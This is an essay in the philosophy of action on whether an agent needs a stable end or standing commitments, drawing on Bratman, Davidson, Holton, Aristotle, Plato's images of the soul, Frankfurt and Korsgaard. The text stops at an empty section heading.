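# Why a goal-directed agent needs a stable end: self-governance, temptation and competing impulses

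## What does it mean to say that an agent needs a stable end?

What a person wants most changes from hour to hour. Some philosophers have long argued that someone who simply acts on whichever desire is strongest at the moment has no coherent character and cannot carry anything through, and so needs a lasting end and the restraint to keep to it. Plato described the problem as a conflict between parts of the soul, and Aristotle called it foolish to live without an aim. Today the subject belongs mostly to the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something rather than have it merely happen, and to decision theory, which studies which choices are rational given an agent's preferences and beliefs. In both fields, an agent is anything that acts on what it wants and believes, though most of the examples are human.

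A translator has a 300-page novel to finish. She manages two pages in an evening, so she needs 150 evenings. Every evening, friends invite her out. At breakfast she would rather spend the evening on the book, and at midnight, on the way home, she wishes she had. But at seven o'clock she would rather go out, and she follows whichever desire is stronger at the time. Each dinner delays the book by only a day, and she never decides to give it up, but she goes out every evening and so never finishes it.

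Even so, she may care enough about the book. Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) describes a smoker in the same position. He would rather give up soon than not, but whenever someone offers him a cigarette, he prefers smoking it to resisting it. He may even want to give up more than he wants any particular cigarette. But smoking this one seems compatible with giving up shortly afterwards, so if he always acts on his strongest desire, he will keep putting off giving up until after the next cigarette. Holton adds that the smoker's preference has to shift as the cigarette comes near, since someone who at all times preferred smoking each cigarette to abstaining, and also wanted to give up, would merely have added up his preferences wrongly.

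### The terms

A desire, in the broad sense that philosophers of action use, is any state that inclines someone towards doing or getting something. It need not feel like a craving. A man who visits a dull relative out of duty wants to go in this sense, though he lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) calls appetite. An end is something an agent wants for its own sake and not merely as a means to something else. The book would be only a means for the translator if she cared just about her fee, but it is an end if she wants the novel to exist in her language and would work on it unpaid.

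A person can want something, even more than anything else, without intending to do it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but he could not rationally intend both. An intention settles what he will do, which his desires leave open. According to the definition in Bratman (1987), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, intentions control conduct, tend to persist without reconsideration, and serve as starting points for reasoning about means.

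A plan is a set of such intentions, usually with gaps to fill in later. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of his own plan to fly home on a Sunday evening. He still has to decide how to get to the airport, but because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, he can rule out the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits. Similarly, if the translator plans to work on weekday evenings, she has already ruled out dinner on Tuesday before anyone invites her, but she still has to work out when to see her friends.

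A temptation is a temporary pull towards an option that the agent ranked lower before and will rank lower again afterwards. The seven o'clock dinner fits this definition. A resolution is an intention formed in order to withstand such a desire. In Holton's example, which closely resembles the translator's case, he judges during the day that it will be best to work this evening, and wants to, but he knows that by evening he will want something else more, so he decides now. He distinguishes breaking a resolution from an ordinary change of plan. Someone who switches restaurants because of a new desire is fickle, but has not broken a resolution. Intentions, plans, resolutions, policies and principles all persist while desires change, so any of them can be called a "standing commitment".

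That leaves akrasia, a Greek word for lack of mastery, which now means acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best. Donald Davidson gave the standard modern definition in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets it out in three conditions: the agent does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. The judgement and the action must also coincide in time, as another survey called *Weakness of Will* makes clear, since otherwise the agent may just have changed her mind. So whether the translator is akratic depends on what she thinks at seven o'clock. If she thinks "I ought to stay in" and reaches for her coat, she is. If her opinion bends along with her desire, and she tells herself that an evening off will do the book good, she is not, though she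 may still have broken a resolution. (Holton reserves the phrase "weakness of will" for the unreasonable breaking of resolutions.)

### Wanting more and judging better

"She wants it more" can mean that her desire for it is stronger, or that she thinks it is better. The two usually go together, and some philosophers have thought that they must. Davidson formulated two principles that many people find obvious. The first is that if someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more if she does either intentionally. The second is that if she judges one thing to be better than another, she wants to do it more. Together, they imply that nobody intentionally does what she judges to be worse.

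R. M. Hare, the Oxford moral philosopher, held that a translator who goes out either could not help it or did not really believe that she ought to stay in. That seems wrong, because people often give in to temptation quite calmly. J. L. Austin described a diner at a college table who takes two portions of an ice cream cut to give each person one. The diner succumbs, perhaps even against his principles, but he does not snatch or gobble. Davidson tried to keep both principles and still make room for akrasia by separating a judgement made in the light of all one's reasons from an unconditional verdict. Most later writers thought that he had left too little room. Bratman, for example, imagines Sam, who has drunk much of a bottle of wine and says flatly that abstaining would be best and that he is drinking anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alfred Mele explains akrasia by arguing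 that the strength of a want can fail to match the agent's evaluation of its object, for instance because a reward is close at hand.

Judgement and action cannot be wholly separate, though. Bratman argues that if judging an option best had no special tie to doing it, deliberating about what would be best would matter no more to action than deliberating about what would be chic. And if a desire drove someone to do what horrified her, we would start to doubt that she was acting freely. It seems sensible to say that judgement normally moves people to act but sometimes fails to.

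An agent's "strongest desire" must mean the desire that would move her now if nothing else intervened, whether or not she thinks it best to follow. If it meant whichever desire the agent ends up acting on, everyone would always follow their strongest desire, including a translator who stayed at her desk, and a warning against doing so would have no content. This definition leaves open whether something else can intervene, and what.

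### Three versions of the claim

People who say that an agent needs a stable end may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims differ a great deal in strength:

- (a) an agent needs some standing commitment besides its present desires;
- (b) an agent needs a lasting order among its ends;
- (c) an agent needs one supreme end, for the sake of which it pursues everything else.

The best support for standing commitments comes from Bratman, who gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. Deliberation takes time and effort, so people cannot do all of it at the moment of action. They also need to coordinate with one another and with themselves at other times. Both reasons would apply to someone with half a dozen unrelated hobbies and no view about what life is for. Bratman calls the ability to settle on plans in advance "a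 kind of universal means", useful for goals of very different sorts. The translator could finish her book with no larger commitment than a rule that keeps four evenings a week free. Critics of even this modest version, Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny among others, regard the supposed rational requirements on intentions as a myth, and think that there are only reasons for acting in one way or another. Their objection is about whether a planner who breaks the requirements is thereby irrational, and it does little to challenge the usefulness of plans.

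An agent with several ends also needs an order among them, because they can conflict. Suppose the translator also has a sick father and sings in a choir, and has a sound plan for each commitment. One evening, she has to choose between a hospital visit, a rehearsal and an overdue chapter. Her separate plans don't determine which should give way. If her mood decides, she is again acting on her strongest present desire, which her commitments were meant to prevent. A lasting order would prevent this, even a loose one in which her father comes first and the choir and the book take turns. An end that orders or limits the others in this way is an overarching end.

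Nothing so far requires that her visits to her father, her singing and her translating all serve one further end. To conclude that she needs a supreme end, we would need an extra premise, perhaps that ends can be ordered only if a single standard measures them all, and philosophers disagree about that. The arguments for planning show that some commitments must outlast the moment, whether an agent has one final end or several.

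### Three senses of "consistent"

An obvious complaint about the translator is that she is inconsistent. It is less obvious what the complaint amounts to.

It might mean that her actions undo one another, as they would if she signed a contract to deliver in spring and then paid for a sailing trip that filled the same months. Bratman's demand on intentions is meant to prevent this. It requires that an agent could carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs about the world were true. The demand still allows some attempts at incompatible things. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is still reasonable, because it improves his chance of hitting one. The translator does fairly well by Bratman's standard, since going to dinner on Tuesday does not erase the pages she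 wrote on an earlier Monday.

She plainly fails to keep her rankings consistent over time, since at breakfast and at seven o'clock she ranks the options for the same evening in opposite orders. But a change in ranking is not always a fault. If the publisher cancelled the novel, she ought to rank the evening's work lower than she did. Her change is suspicious because she has learned nothing new by seven, and by midnight her old ranking has returned.

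Consistency can also mean that someone's conduct expresses a recognisable character. She is consistent in a thin version of this sense, since her friends know exactly what she will do tonight. If she still lacks a character, it must be because character is more than a predictable pattern and involves some connection between what a person does and what she stands for. That idea needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the other two senses of consistency.

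### Aristotle on living without an aim

The idea that a good life has a direction is older than Aristotle. In *Aristotle vs. Theognis*, George Couvalis follows Daniel Russell in attributing to Plato the view that a good life is organised around a worthy goal rather than being a collection of pleasant experiences. But the earliest direct statement that it is foolish to live without a goal seems to be in Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics*, from the fourth century BCE. Aristotle writes that everyone able to live by their own decisions ought to set up some aim for living finely, such as honour, reputation, wealth or education, and look to it in everything they do. He calls not organising one's life in relation to some goal "a mark of great foolishness".

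Aristotle gives no argument for this beyond the charge of foolishness. He then asks which goods living well consists in, as distinct from things it merely requires, like breathing. The word "ought" is uncertain, because Brad Inwood and Raphael Woolf, who translated the passage, take it from a note in the margin of the text. The remark also leaves open which aim to have, since a life organised around wealth would satisfy it as well as one organised around education. But it seems to call for a single aim governing all of a person's actions, which puts it at the strong end of the three versions. Couvalis warns against reading it as praise of monomania, because Aristotle elsewhere insists that a good human life includes parents, children, friends and fellow citizens.

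Aristotle uses two Greek words, *skopos*, a target, and *telos*, an end. In Peter Saint-Andre's translation *Eudemian Ethics I.2* (2026), the fool fails to organise life around "something that makes it complete", which requires much more than having a goal. The translator's note in a 2024 edition of the *Nicomachean Ethics* explains that *telos* can mean either a good that someone consciously pursues or the completion of a thing, and that the two do not always coincide. Finishing the novel is certainly the translator's goal, but it may or may not complete her life, and one can accept that she needs the goal without having a view on whether it would.

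Couvalis also raises the objection that some people prize what comes by luck, love above all, and the thrill of getting it by taking a chance. A life devoted to such goods would avoid commitments and stay as open as possible. Aristotle rules out this life without argument. Couvalis suggests a partial defence, that "win good things by taking great risks" is too vague an aim, and gives too little control over events, to direct anyone's behaviour. The defence is partial because it shows only that the gambler's life has little direction, which the gambler could readily admit, not that having little direction is foolish.

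Aristotle does give an argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his other main work on the subject. The text, reprinted in *Aristotle on the Goal of Human Life*, begins with examples of people making bridles for the sake of riding, and riding to war for the sake of victory. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on for ever and desire would be "empty and vain", so they must want some things for themselves. This is a good argument that ends exist, but it does not show that every series stops at the same one, just as roads that all end somewhere need not end in the same town. Aristotle says only that *if* there is some end for which we want everything else, it is the chief good, and later in the same book he allows that there may be more than one.

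Aristotle then asks whether knowing the chief good would make a great difference to life, and whether we would be more likely to hit what is right if, like archers, we had a mark to aim at. His rhetorical questions support the value of knowing one's target, if there is one. But the translator has a target every evening, a table for eight o'clock, and always hits it, so the archer comparison leaves open whether the target must stay the same over time.

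Aristotle comes closer to her a page later, when he explains why a young man gets little from lectures on how to live. He blames the habit of pursuing each object in turn "as passion directs" rather than age itself, since some people are youthful in character all their lives. Knowledge of the good does not benefit people who live that way, he says, just as it does not benefit the akratic.

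## What do the classic images of the divided soul show?

Plato drew several portraits of the kind of people his student Aristotle complained about a generation later, those who live "as passion directs". He usually divided a person into parts that struggle over what to do, gave one part the right to rule, and described how it might get the others to obey. Anyone who uses these images to argue that an agent needs a stable end has to explain how a ruling part differs from a desire that happens to be winning.

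### Thirst, anger and the city

Plato argues for dividing the soul in Book IV of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in the 1930s for *Plato in Twelve Volumes*). Socrates starts from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. Apparent exceptions involve more than one thing. If a man stands still and waves his hands, one part of him is at rest and another is moving. If an archer seems to push the bow away and pull it closer at once, one hand is pushing and the other is pulling.

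Some people are thirsty but refuse to drink, perhaps because a doctor has told them not to. Thirst draws them towards the drink and something else draws them back. Since these are opposites, Socrates concludes that the soul has at least two parts: reason, which calculates and forbids, and appetite, which hungers, thirsts and lusts. He first establishes that thirst is a desire for drink, not for *good* drink. If thirst aimed at what was good for the drinker, it would vanish when they learned that the water was foul, and reason would have nothing to oppose.

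The third part is spirit, the source of anger and pride. Socrates has heard that a man called Leontius noticed corpses at the place of execution and felt both a desire to look and disgust. He covered his head for a while, then ran up to the corpses and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. Since anger can oppose appetite, it is not a kind of appetite. It is not reason either, since small children and animals have plenty of anger.

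Johnstone (2013), in *Anarchic Souls*, stresses that an ordinary conflict of desires does not prove that the soul is divided. Desire and aversion must directly oppose each other, at the same time and over the same object. If the translator wants both to go out to dinner and to finish a chapter, she wants two things that won't fit into one evening. It also doesn't count if she changes her ranking of the two between breakfast and seven o'clock, because the principle allows opposites at different times. She has a divided soul in this sense only if, at seven, she both wants to go out and is averse to going.

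The argument also doesn't settle which part should win. Plato argues separately that reason should rule because it is wise and plans for the whole soul. It knows what benefits each part and all three together, whereas thirst is only a desire for drink. Socrates calls reason small and says that appetite makes up most of the soul, so reason depends on upbringing to rule. Good teaching strengthens reason, while music calms spirit and makes it reason's ally, so that it comes when called, like a sheepdog. Plato defines temperance as the agreement of all three parts that reason should rule.

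Socrates is optimistic that spirit will side with reason, and doubts that anyone has ever felt it side with appetite instead. Shorey admits in his notes that this is an exaggeration if taken literally, and contrasts it with Euripides' Medea, who knows that what she is about to do is evil but finds her anger stronger than her judgement. Her example shows that anger, like appetite, can tempt people to act against reason.

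Socrates finds the soul's three parts in a city too, where rulers deliberate, soldiers fight, and a much larger class produces goods and earns money. He calls both a city and a person just when each of their three parts does its own work.

### The beast, the horses and the puppet

Near the end of Book IX of *The Republic*, Socrates builds a model of the soul out of three creatures. The largest is a beast with a ring of heads, some tame and some wild, which it can grow and change at will. The second largest is a lion, and the smallest is a man. He joins them and covers them with the shape of a human being, so that anyone who sees only the outside sees a single person. The man stands for reason, the lion for spirit and the beast for appetite.

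The man ought to rule, but he cannot do it by force. Socrates compares him to a farmer who cultivates the tame heads, stops the wild ones from growing, makes an ally of the lion, and cares for them all together. If someone indulges the beast and starves the man, the beast and the lion will drag the man wherever they like. Socrates adds that people whose inner man is too weak to rule should accept direction from outside, just as we direct children until they have a ruler within themselves.

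Plato's *Phaedrus* has a harsher picture, in which reason is a charioteer driving two winged horses. The white horse loves honour, has a sense of shame and obeys spoken commands. The dark horse is nearly deaf and barely yields to whip and goad. When the driver sees a beautiful boy, the dark horse bolts towards him, but the sight reminds the driver of Beauty itself, and he falls back in awe, hauling on the reins until both horses sit down. The dark horse tries again, and the driver bloodies its mouth. After this happens enough times, the dark horse is frightened into following his lead.

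Unlike Ulysses, who had sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens, the driver restrains himself at the moment of temptation. He can do so partly because he loves something of his own and does not merely forbid what the horses want. But his methods don't fit well with the idea that temperance is agreement, because the dark horse has learned to be afraid, which doesn't mean it accepts that the driver should be in charge.

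In Plato's *Laws*, in R. G. Bury's translation (1926), the ruling part of the soul has hardly any force. An Athenian visitor asks his companions to imagine that each of us is a puppet of the gods. Our passions, including pleasure, pain, fear and confidence, are hard cords that pull us in opposite directions. Calculation, by which we judge which passions are good and which are bad, is a soft cord of gold. The Athenian says we should always follow the golden cord, but because calculation is "gentle rather than forceful", it needs helpers. One of them is law, which he defines as calculation that has become the public decree of a city. For an individual, a deadline with a penalty might serve the same purpose. Wine intensifies the passions and drives out thought, leaving a grown man with as little self-control as a young child.

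### Leaking jars and unused laws

The *Gorgias*, also by Plato, contains an image with no ruler in it. Two men each have many jars to fill with wine, honey, milk and other things that are hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he can rest once he has filled them. The other man's jars leak, so he must keep filling them day and night or suffer terribly. The jars stand for appetites, and Socrates recommends the orderly life, in which a person is content with what he has.

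Callicles, the ambitious young man Socrates is talking to, is unmoved. He replies that a man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone, because pleasure consists in the pouring. Socrates asks whether someone with an itch would then live happily by scratching all his life. The example is funny, but it does not show that pouring is worthless. Johnstone (2015), in *Tyrannized Souls*, finds a better answer in both the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*, which is that bodily appetites quickly return, or even multiply, when satisfied, and that having many unsatisfied desires is painful. Whether this is true of a particular appetite is an empirical question. The translator's dinners may well not increase her craving for dinners, but their pleasure is gone by morning, while the pages she has written remain.

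Aristotle also uses the image of a city, but to distinguish two kinds of failure. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares the akratic person to a city that passes all the right decrees and has good laws but makes no use of them. He compares the wicked person to a city that uses its laws but has bad ones. The akratic city needs only a way to enforce the laws it already has, and the comparison does not provide one.

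### Strength and authority

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, explained why a law can keep its standing when nobody obeys it. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he thinks that an animal that follows a bait into a trap acts according to its nature, while a man who foresees the same ruin and goes after the bait anyway acts against his. The strength of the desire cannot explain the difference, since both follow their strongest desire. But the man also has a reasonable concern for his own life as a whole, and Butler holds that this concern has authority over a passing desire whether or not it has the power to stop it. He says the same of conscience. Either can lose to a desire and keep its authority, just as a lawful government can lose to rebels and still be the lawful government.

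Butler argues that if only the strength of our motives mattered, no action could be contrary to human nature, because every action would follow the strongest motive. He bases the authority of conscience on its function, which is to survey and judge our other motives. One might object that judging something does not give one authority over it, since a theatre critic judges plays but has no right to close them. Plato's ground for the rule of reason seems firmer, because reason serves the other parts of the soul by considering what is good for all of them.

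| Image | What the parts stand for | What should rule | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty man and city | Reason, spirit, appetite; rulers, soldiers, producers | Reason; the rulers | Education, alliance with spirit, agreement |
| Man, lion and beast | Reason, spirit, appetite | The man | Cultivation of the tame heads, alliance with the lion |
| Charioteer | Driver: reason; white horse: honour; dark horse: lust | The driver | Commands for the white horse, force and repetition for the dark one |
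| Puppet | Golden cord: calculation; hard cords: passions | The golden cord | A gentle pull, with law as a helper |
| Leaking jars | Jars: appetites | No ruler appears | Contentment with what one has |
| Aristotle's city | Laws: correct judgement | The laws | Actually using them |
| Butler's constitution | Passions, self-love, conscience | Reasonable self-love and conscience | Reflection, which has the right to rule but may lack the power |

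In several of these images, the part that ought to rule is smaller or softer than the others. If the images are right, it is a poor plan to wait until temptation arrives and hope the better motive is stronger. The agent has to do most of the work earlier, through training, alliances and laws.

### The man who treats his desires as equals

Plato gives his fullest portrait of a life without a ruling part in Book VIII of the *Republic*. The "democratic man" indulges whatever appetite the day brings. Some days he drinks wine and listens to the flute, and on others he drinks only water and diets. He exercises, then idles, then seems to take up philosophy. He often jumps up in political meetings and says whatever enters his head. He rushes into soldiering when he admires soldiers and into business when he admires businessmen. He calls this life pleasant, free and happy, and keeps to it until he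 dies. He is "democratic" because he lets each desire rule his soul in turn, as if it had been chosen by lot, the way Athens filled many of its public offices.

Scholars disagree about what rules the democratic man. According to McAleer, in *The Decline and Fall of the Ideal City-Soul*, it is his unnecessary appetites, roughly those that we could train ourselves out of and that do us no good. Many other commentators also think that appetite rules him in one way or another. McAleer's reading explains how Socrates can describe five types of person but only three parts of the soul. Dividing the appetites into kinds gives each type its own ruler, with necessary appetites ruling the money-loving "oligarchic man", who ranks just above the democratic man.

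Johnstone replies that a succession of desires of every kind rules the democratic man, and that no part of his soul rules for long. A man ruled by a taste for luxury would hardly restrict himself to water without some further purpose, and Plato mentions none. Every soul in the *Republic* has desires that come from reason and spirit as well as from appetite, so someone who treats all his desires as equals should sometimes act on those from reason and spirit. The better types each organise their lives around one object, whether wisdom, honour or money, but the democratic man does not, as one would expect if his soul has no lasting ruler.

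Those who think appetite rules Plato's democratic man explain his dieting and philosophy in several ways. Myles Burnyeat suggested that these interests derive from bodily desires, as the love of money does. Johnstone answers that money is a special case because it buys food, drink and sex, which attending political meetings does not provide. Others say that the man does everything for fun, but Plato gives each part of the soul its own pleasures, so acting for fun would not make all his desires appetites. Johnstone admits that the description alone does not prove his reading, but it seems the more natural one. McAleer comes close to it, remarking that such a life is less a democracy than an anarchy, since "do whatever you want" gives no guidance about what to want.

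On Johnstone's reading, the democratic man is a harder case than the translator for anyone who thinks that we need a stable end. The translator regrets her evenings, but he has no regrets, and since he thinks all his desires equally good, he never acts against his own judgement. He even keeps a lifelong commitment to refuse no desire its turn. Some interpreters conclude that freedom is his goal. Johnstone thinks that freedom is only a constraint, which stops him from restraining any desire but gives him nothing to organise his life around. It is not an overarching end, because it neither orders nor limits his other ends.

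Johnstone lists four faults in the democratic man. He lacks the oligarchic man's restraint, his life has no order, he cannot tell better desires from worse, and nothing in him checks the growth of the worst. He could dismiss the first three, since he denies that any desire is better than another and does not want order. The last ought to worry him, because a desire he would never have chosen might take over. But the *Republic* offers little evidence that this happens to people like him, since he goes on as before and it is his son who comes to harm.

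### The man with one ruling passion

In Book IX of *The Republic*, bad company draws a young man into a lawless life and plants in him a master passion, which Socrates calls "a sort of monstrous winged drone". The passion drives out whatever decent opinions and sense of shame he has left. He spends his money on feasting and drinking, then robs his parents, and then breaks into houses and temples. Socrates calls him the tyrannical man and ranks him the worst and most miserable of all the character types he describes.

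Johnstone argues that a single, persistent desire for bodily pleasure rules the tyrannical man, and compares him to an addict who will do anything for the next dose. Parry, in *The Unhappy Tyrant and the Craft of Inner Rule* (2007), describes the ruling force as erotic passion, but Johnstone argues that it is broader than a desire for sex, because the young man also pursues feasting and drink. Johnstone rules out a lust for power, since most tyrannical men end up as petty criminals, and those who seize a city want power only for what it brings. Johnstone also rules out the whole class of "lawless" appetites, which most people experience only in dreams, because a tyranny has one ruler.

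The tyrant has a lasting end and subordinates everything else to it. He plans and is relentless, so he has the direction his father lacked. If one stable aim were enough for a good life, he should rank above his father. Zena Hitz denies that the tyrant has any dominant end, which would remove the difficulty, but Johnstone's account better explains how he could seize and hold a city.

Julia Annas and Nickolas Pappas saw a flaw in Plato's scheme. If Socrates ranks souls by how unified they are, the democratic man should come last, because his soul has no unity. Johnstone replies that Socrates ranks souls by how much power their worse parts have over the better. In the oligarchic man, better appetites hold down worse ones. In the democratic man they are equals, and in the tyrannical man the worse ones rule. This reading answers the objection, but it also means that Plato doesn't support the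 idea that any stable end will do.

The image of the tyrannical man also suggests what a ruling end must be like. Socrates says that the tyrannical man's soul, taken as a whole, is the least able to do what it desires. His ruling passion controls what he does, but it destroys whatever else he might have cared about. Johnstone calls this passion a slave as well as a ruler, because it has to keep satisfying many other appetites. Reason, by contrast, is supposed to rule for the benefit of every part of the soul. An end that leaves no room for a person's other ends may therefore give her life a direction and still be a bad ruler.

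Some readers doubt Plato's portrait of the tyrant. Annas remarked that such a tyrant "would not last a week", and McAleer thinks the portrait fits an addict better than a cold, calculating dictator. Johnstone answers that a madman's ruthless focus could bring him to power. If the critics are right, though, the lesson about singleness of aim becomes stronger, because a calculating tyrant can pursue a terrible end with excellent self-control.

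### Is a person like a city?

Bernard Williams attacked the comparison between city and soul in a 1973 essay. He found two conflicting ideas in Plato. One is that "just" means the same of a city as of a person, so that each is just when its three parts do their own work. The other is that a city gets its qualities from its citizens, as Thrace has a reputation for spirit because Thracians are spirited. If we apply the second idea to justice, a just city must consist of just people, in whom reason rules. But under the first idea the just city has a large working class, and Plato thinks its members have strong appetites and weak reason. The just city then seems to consist mostly of people who are not just. Williams found a similar confusion in the democratic city, which is supposed to contain every type of character but also to get its own character from democratic men.

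One reply is that Plato never meant the citizens to match their city. Johnstone, following G. R. F. Ferrari, argues that the democratic man resembles the democratic city only in structure, since both hand out power by lot, and that Plato need not have filled the city with such men. We can then read the remark about Thracians more modestly, as saying that spirit in a city has to come from somewhere. This reading removes the contradiction, but it also removes much of the evidence that the analogy seemed to provide. If a soul need only resemble a city in structure, we have to find out independently whether it does. Socrates seems to accept this, because he promises to revise the account of the city if it does not fit the individual, and then uses the thirsty man to make a separate argument.

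Williams also asked how appetite can obey. Workers obey their rulers because they understand orders. If appetite is to accept the rule of reason in the same way, it must have a little reason of its own, and it starts to look like a small person. The ruling part also looks like a person, since the man inside the model of the soul forms alliances and farms the beast's heads. If he too contains a lion and a beast, he needs a further man inside him, and so on without end. If he doesn't, Plato has explained how a person can be united by assuming that there is already a united person inside. The puppet image has a similar problem, because someone has to decide to go along with the golden cord, and that someone cannot be one of the cords.

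Philosophers have often made this objection to psychological theories that divide the mind, and Daniel Dennett gave a well-known answer. He argued that a theory can include little people if each is simpler than the person whose behaviour they explain, because each can then be explained by still simpler ones, until the parts are too simple to need that kind of explanation. Appetite may fit this description, since it could learn to stop at a command, as a dog does, without understanding why. Plato's reason fits it badly, because it deliberates about the good of the whole soul, and that deliberation is most of what we wanted to explain.

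A second answer does without the little ruler. Richard Kraut and George Klosko hold that a part of the soul "rules" when its characteristic object sets the goals of the person's whole life. Spirit rules someone, for example, if he organises his life around honour. Ruling in this sense differs from winning on a particular occasion, since a man who lives for honour keeps that goal even when he stops to eat lunch. But this account leaves the person as a whole to adopt the goal, so it does not explain how someone with three sources of desire acts as one agent. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary moral philosopher, takes up that problem using Plato's analogy between the city and the soul, and looks for a person's unity in a constitution that all the parts share.

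## Is someone who always follows the strongest desire still an agent?

Plato's democratic man at least has a policy of giving every desire its turn. In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a "wanton", who lacks even that policy. He has desires but does not care which of them moves him. Frankfurt denied that a wanton is a person. Korsgaard goes further and argues that someone pushed about by one passing impulse after another does not act at all. If she is right, no one can be an agent without a lasting principle.

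### Wanting to want

People have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order one. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats addicts. She might want to crave a drug, so as to understand her patients, without wanting to take any. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that people have a second-order volition when they want a certain desire to be their will, meaning the desire that leads them to act.

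Frankfurt compares two drug addicts, who may both crave the drug and also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants the craving to lose, so when it wins, it moves him against his wishes. The wanton has no second-order volitions, meaning he has no preference about which desire wins. He can reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he should act on the craving. Frankfurt puts animals and small children in the same class. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that Frankfurt's use of "person", which excludes wantons, is a bit stipulative, because most of us would still call an adult without second-order volitions a person. That seems right, and Frankfurt himself describes the wanton as acting.

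Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are themselves desires, and that someone might not care which of them prevailed. If the unwilling addict needs a second-order volition to make the desire to abstain his own, he seems to need a third-order volition to make the second-order one his own, and so on without end. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can stop the series by committing himself decisively to a desire. But then the commitment alone makes the desire his own, and it is hard to see why he could not have committed himself directly to the first-order desire.

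### The argument against particularistic willing

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) makes a similar complaint about the old picture of reason and passion as opponents, which she calls the "Combat Model". If someone's actions are only the outcome of a fight between forces inside her, Korsgaard asks, how do they differ from blushes and twitches? Adding a person who chooses between the forces doesn't clearly help. If this person is neither reason nor passion, it is unclear on what basis she could choose, and if she already sides with reason, it is unclear how she could ever choose passion.

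Korsgaard instead gives the parts of the soul different jobs, as a constitution does for the parts of a state. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. This happens even without conflict, since a thirsty person who drinks has decided to act on her thirst. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, compares this to a country. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself. If the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because the constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, if a desire bypasses reason and directly causes a movement, something has happened inside the person, but she has not acted.

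The comparison does not prove that an agent needs a constitution. For that Korsgaard has a separate argument, which appears in its fullest form in Korsgaard (2009), *Self-Constitution*. Garnett's reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. A being that identifies only with its passing incentives, and not with any principle for choosing among them, is not an agent but "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
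2. A particularistic willer, who wills something for one case with no implication for any other, can identify only with its passing incentives.
3. So a particularistic willer is not an agent.
4. So an agent must identify with a principle of choice, which applies to more than one case.

An incentive here is a desire that inclines someone to act. A particularistic willer moves from one incentive to the next without seeing any of them as an instance of a kind. Smith (2005) explains in *Willing and Normativity* that someone who judges each situation differently because the details differ is not a particularistic willer, since her judgement would apply again if the details recurred. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in *Agency and Responsibility*, Korsgaard says that if all her decisions were "particular and anomalous", nothing would distinguish her acting from a collection of impulses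 working through her body.

Korsgaard supports the first premise by considering someone who wants to do two incompatible things and has a principle that favours one of them. She can regard the choice as her own only if she regards the principle as expressing herself. Otherwise the principle is just a third force that happens to strengthen one of the desires, and she only watches the outcome.

Korsgaard calls the conclusion the categorical imperative, Kant's name for the rule that one should act only on principles that one could will as universal laws. She distinguishes this from the moral law, a further step that concerns the principles all rational beings could act on together. Garnett points out that so far Korsgaard is asking only that people act on what they take to be reasons. If the translator goes out to dinner because a friend is emigrating in the morning, she must accept that a friend's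 emigrating would count in favour of dinner on another such evening. She need not foresee every exception, provided she is willing to revise her principle when she meets one.

### Does an agent need a principle?

Garnett's first objection is that a higher-order desire could do the same job as a principle. To identify with a desire is to experience it as expressing oneself. If the translator wants her desire to work to prevail, and identifies with that higher-order want, she is not a spectator when it prevails. Korsgaard might reply that a higher-order desire is still one more force inside her, and that she would notice this if she reflected longer. But people can step back from principles too. Someone who has always lived thriftily may notice that her parents drilled thrift into her, and wonder whether to go on with it. She would then need a further principle, and Korsgaard would face the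 same regress as Frankfurt.

Korsgaard's general answer to the regress is that some principles are constitutive of reasoning and choosing. Following them is part of what it is to reason and choose, so nobody needs a further reason to follow them. Garnett allows that this may be correct, but Korsgaard cannot rely on it here, because her argument against particularistic willing is supposed to prove that action has such principles. He adds that most of us escape the regress simply by ceasing to reflect when we have to act. We then act on whatever we still identify with, which may be a principle or a desire.

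Garnett also asks why the higher-order desire has to be general. He takes an example from Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption, but then finds that she cannot sign the papers. She still thinks the reasons favour adoption, but she sides with her desire to keep this child. She has no principle that other mothers should do the same, or even that she should do the same with another child, yet it would be odd to say that she did not act.

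In a footnote, Korsgaard considers a particularistic willer who tries to separate himself from his incentives by saying of each one, "I am the one who acts on *that* incentive." She replies that he can only mean "the one I am acting on now", so his thought is empty. Garnett answers that someone can think of a thing as belonging to a type and still want only that one thing. A child knows his blanket is a blanket but does not want any other, even one exactly like it. Likewise, the mother can describe her desire in general terms without wanting to act on every desire that fits the description.

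Korsgaard is still right that reflective people sometimes have to take sides among their desires, and that someone who never did, like the wanton, would be missing something. The mother does take a side, but she can do so on one occasion without a lasting commitment, so this part of the argument does not show that agents need standing commitments.

### Jeremy's evening

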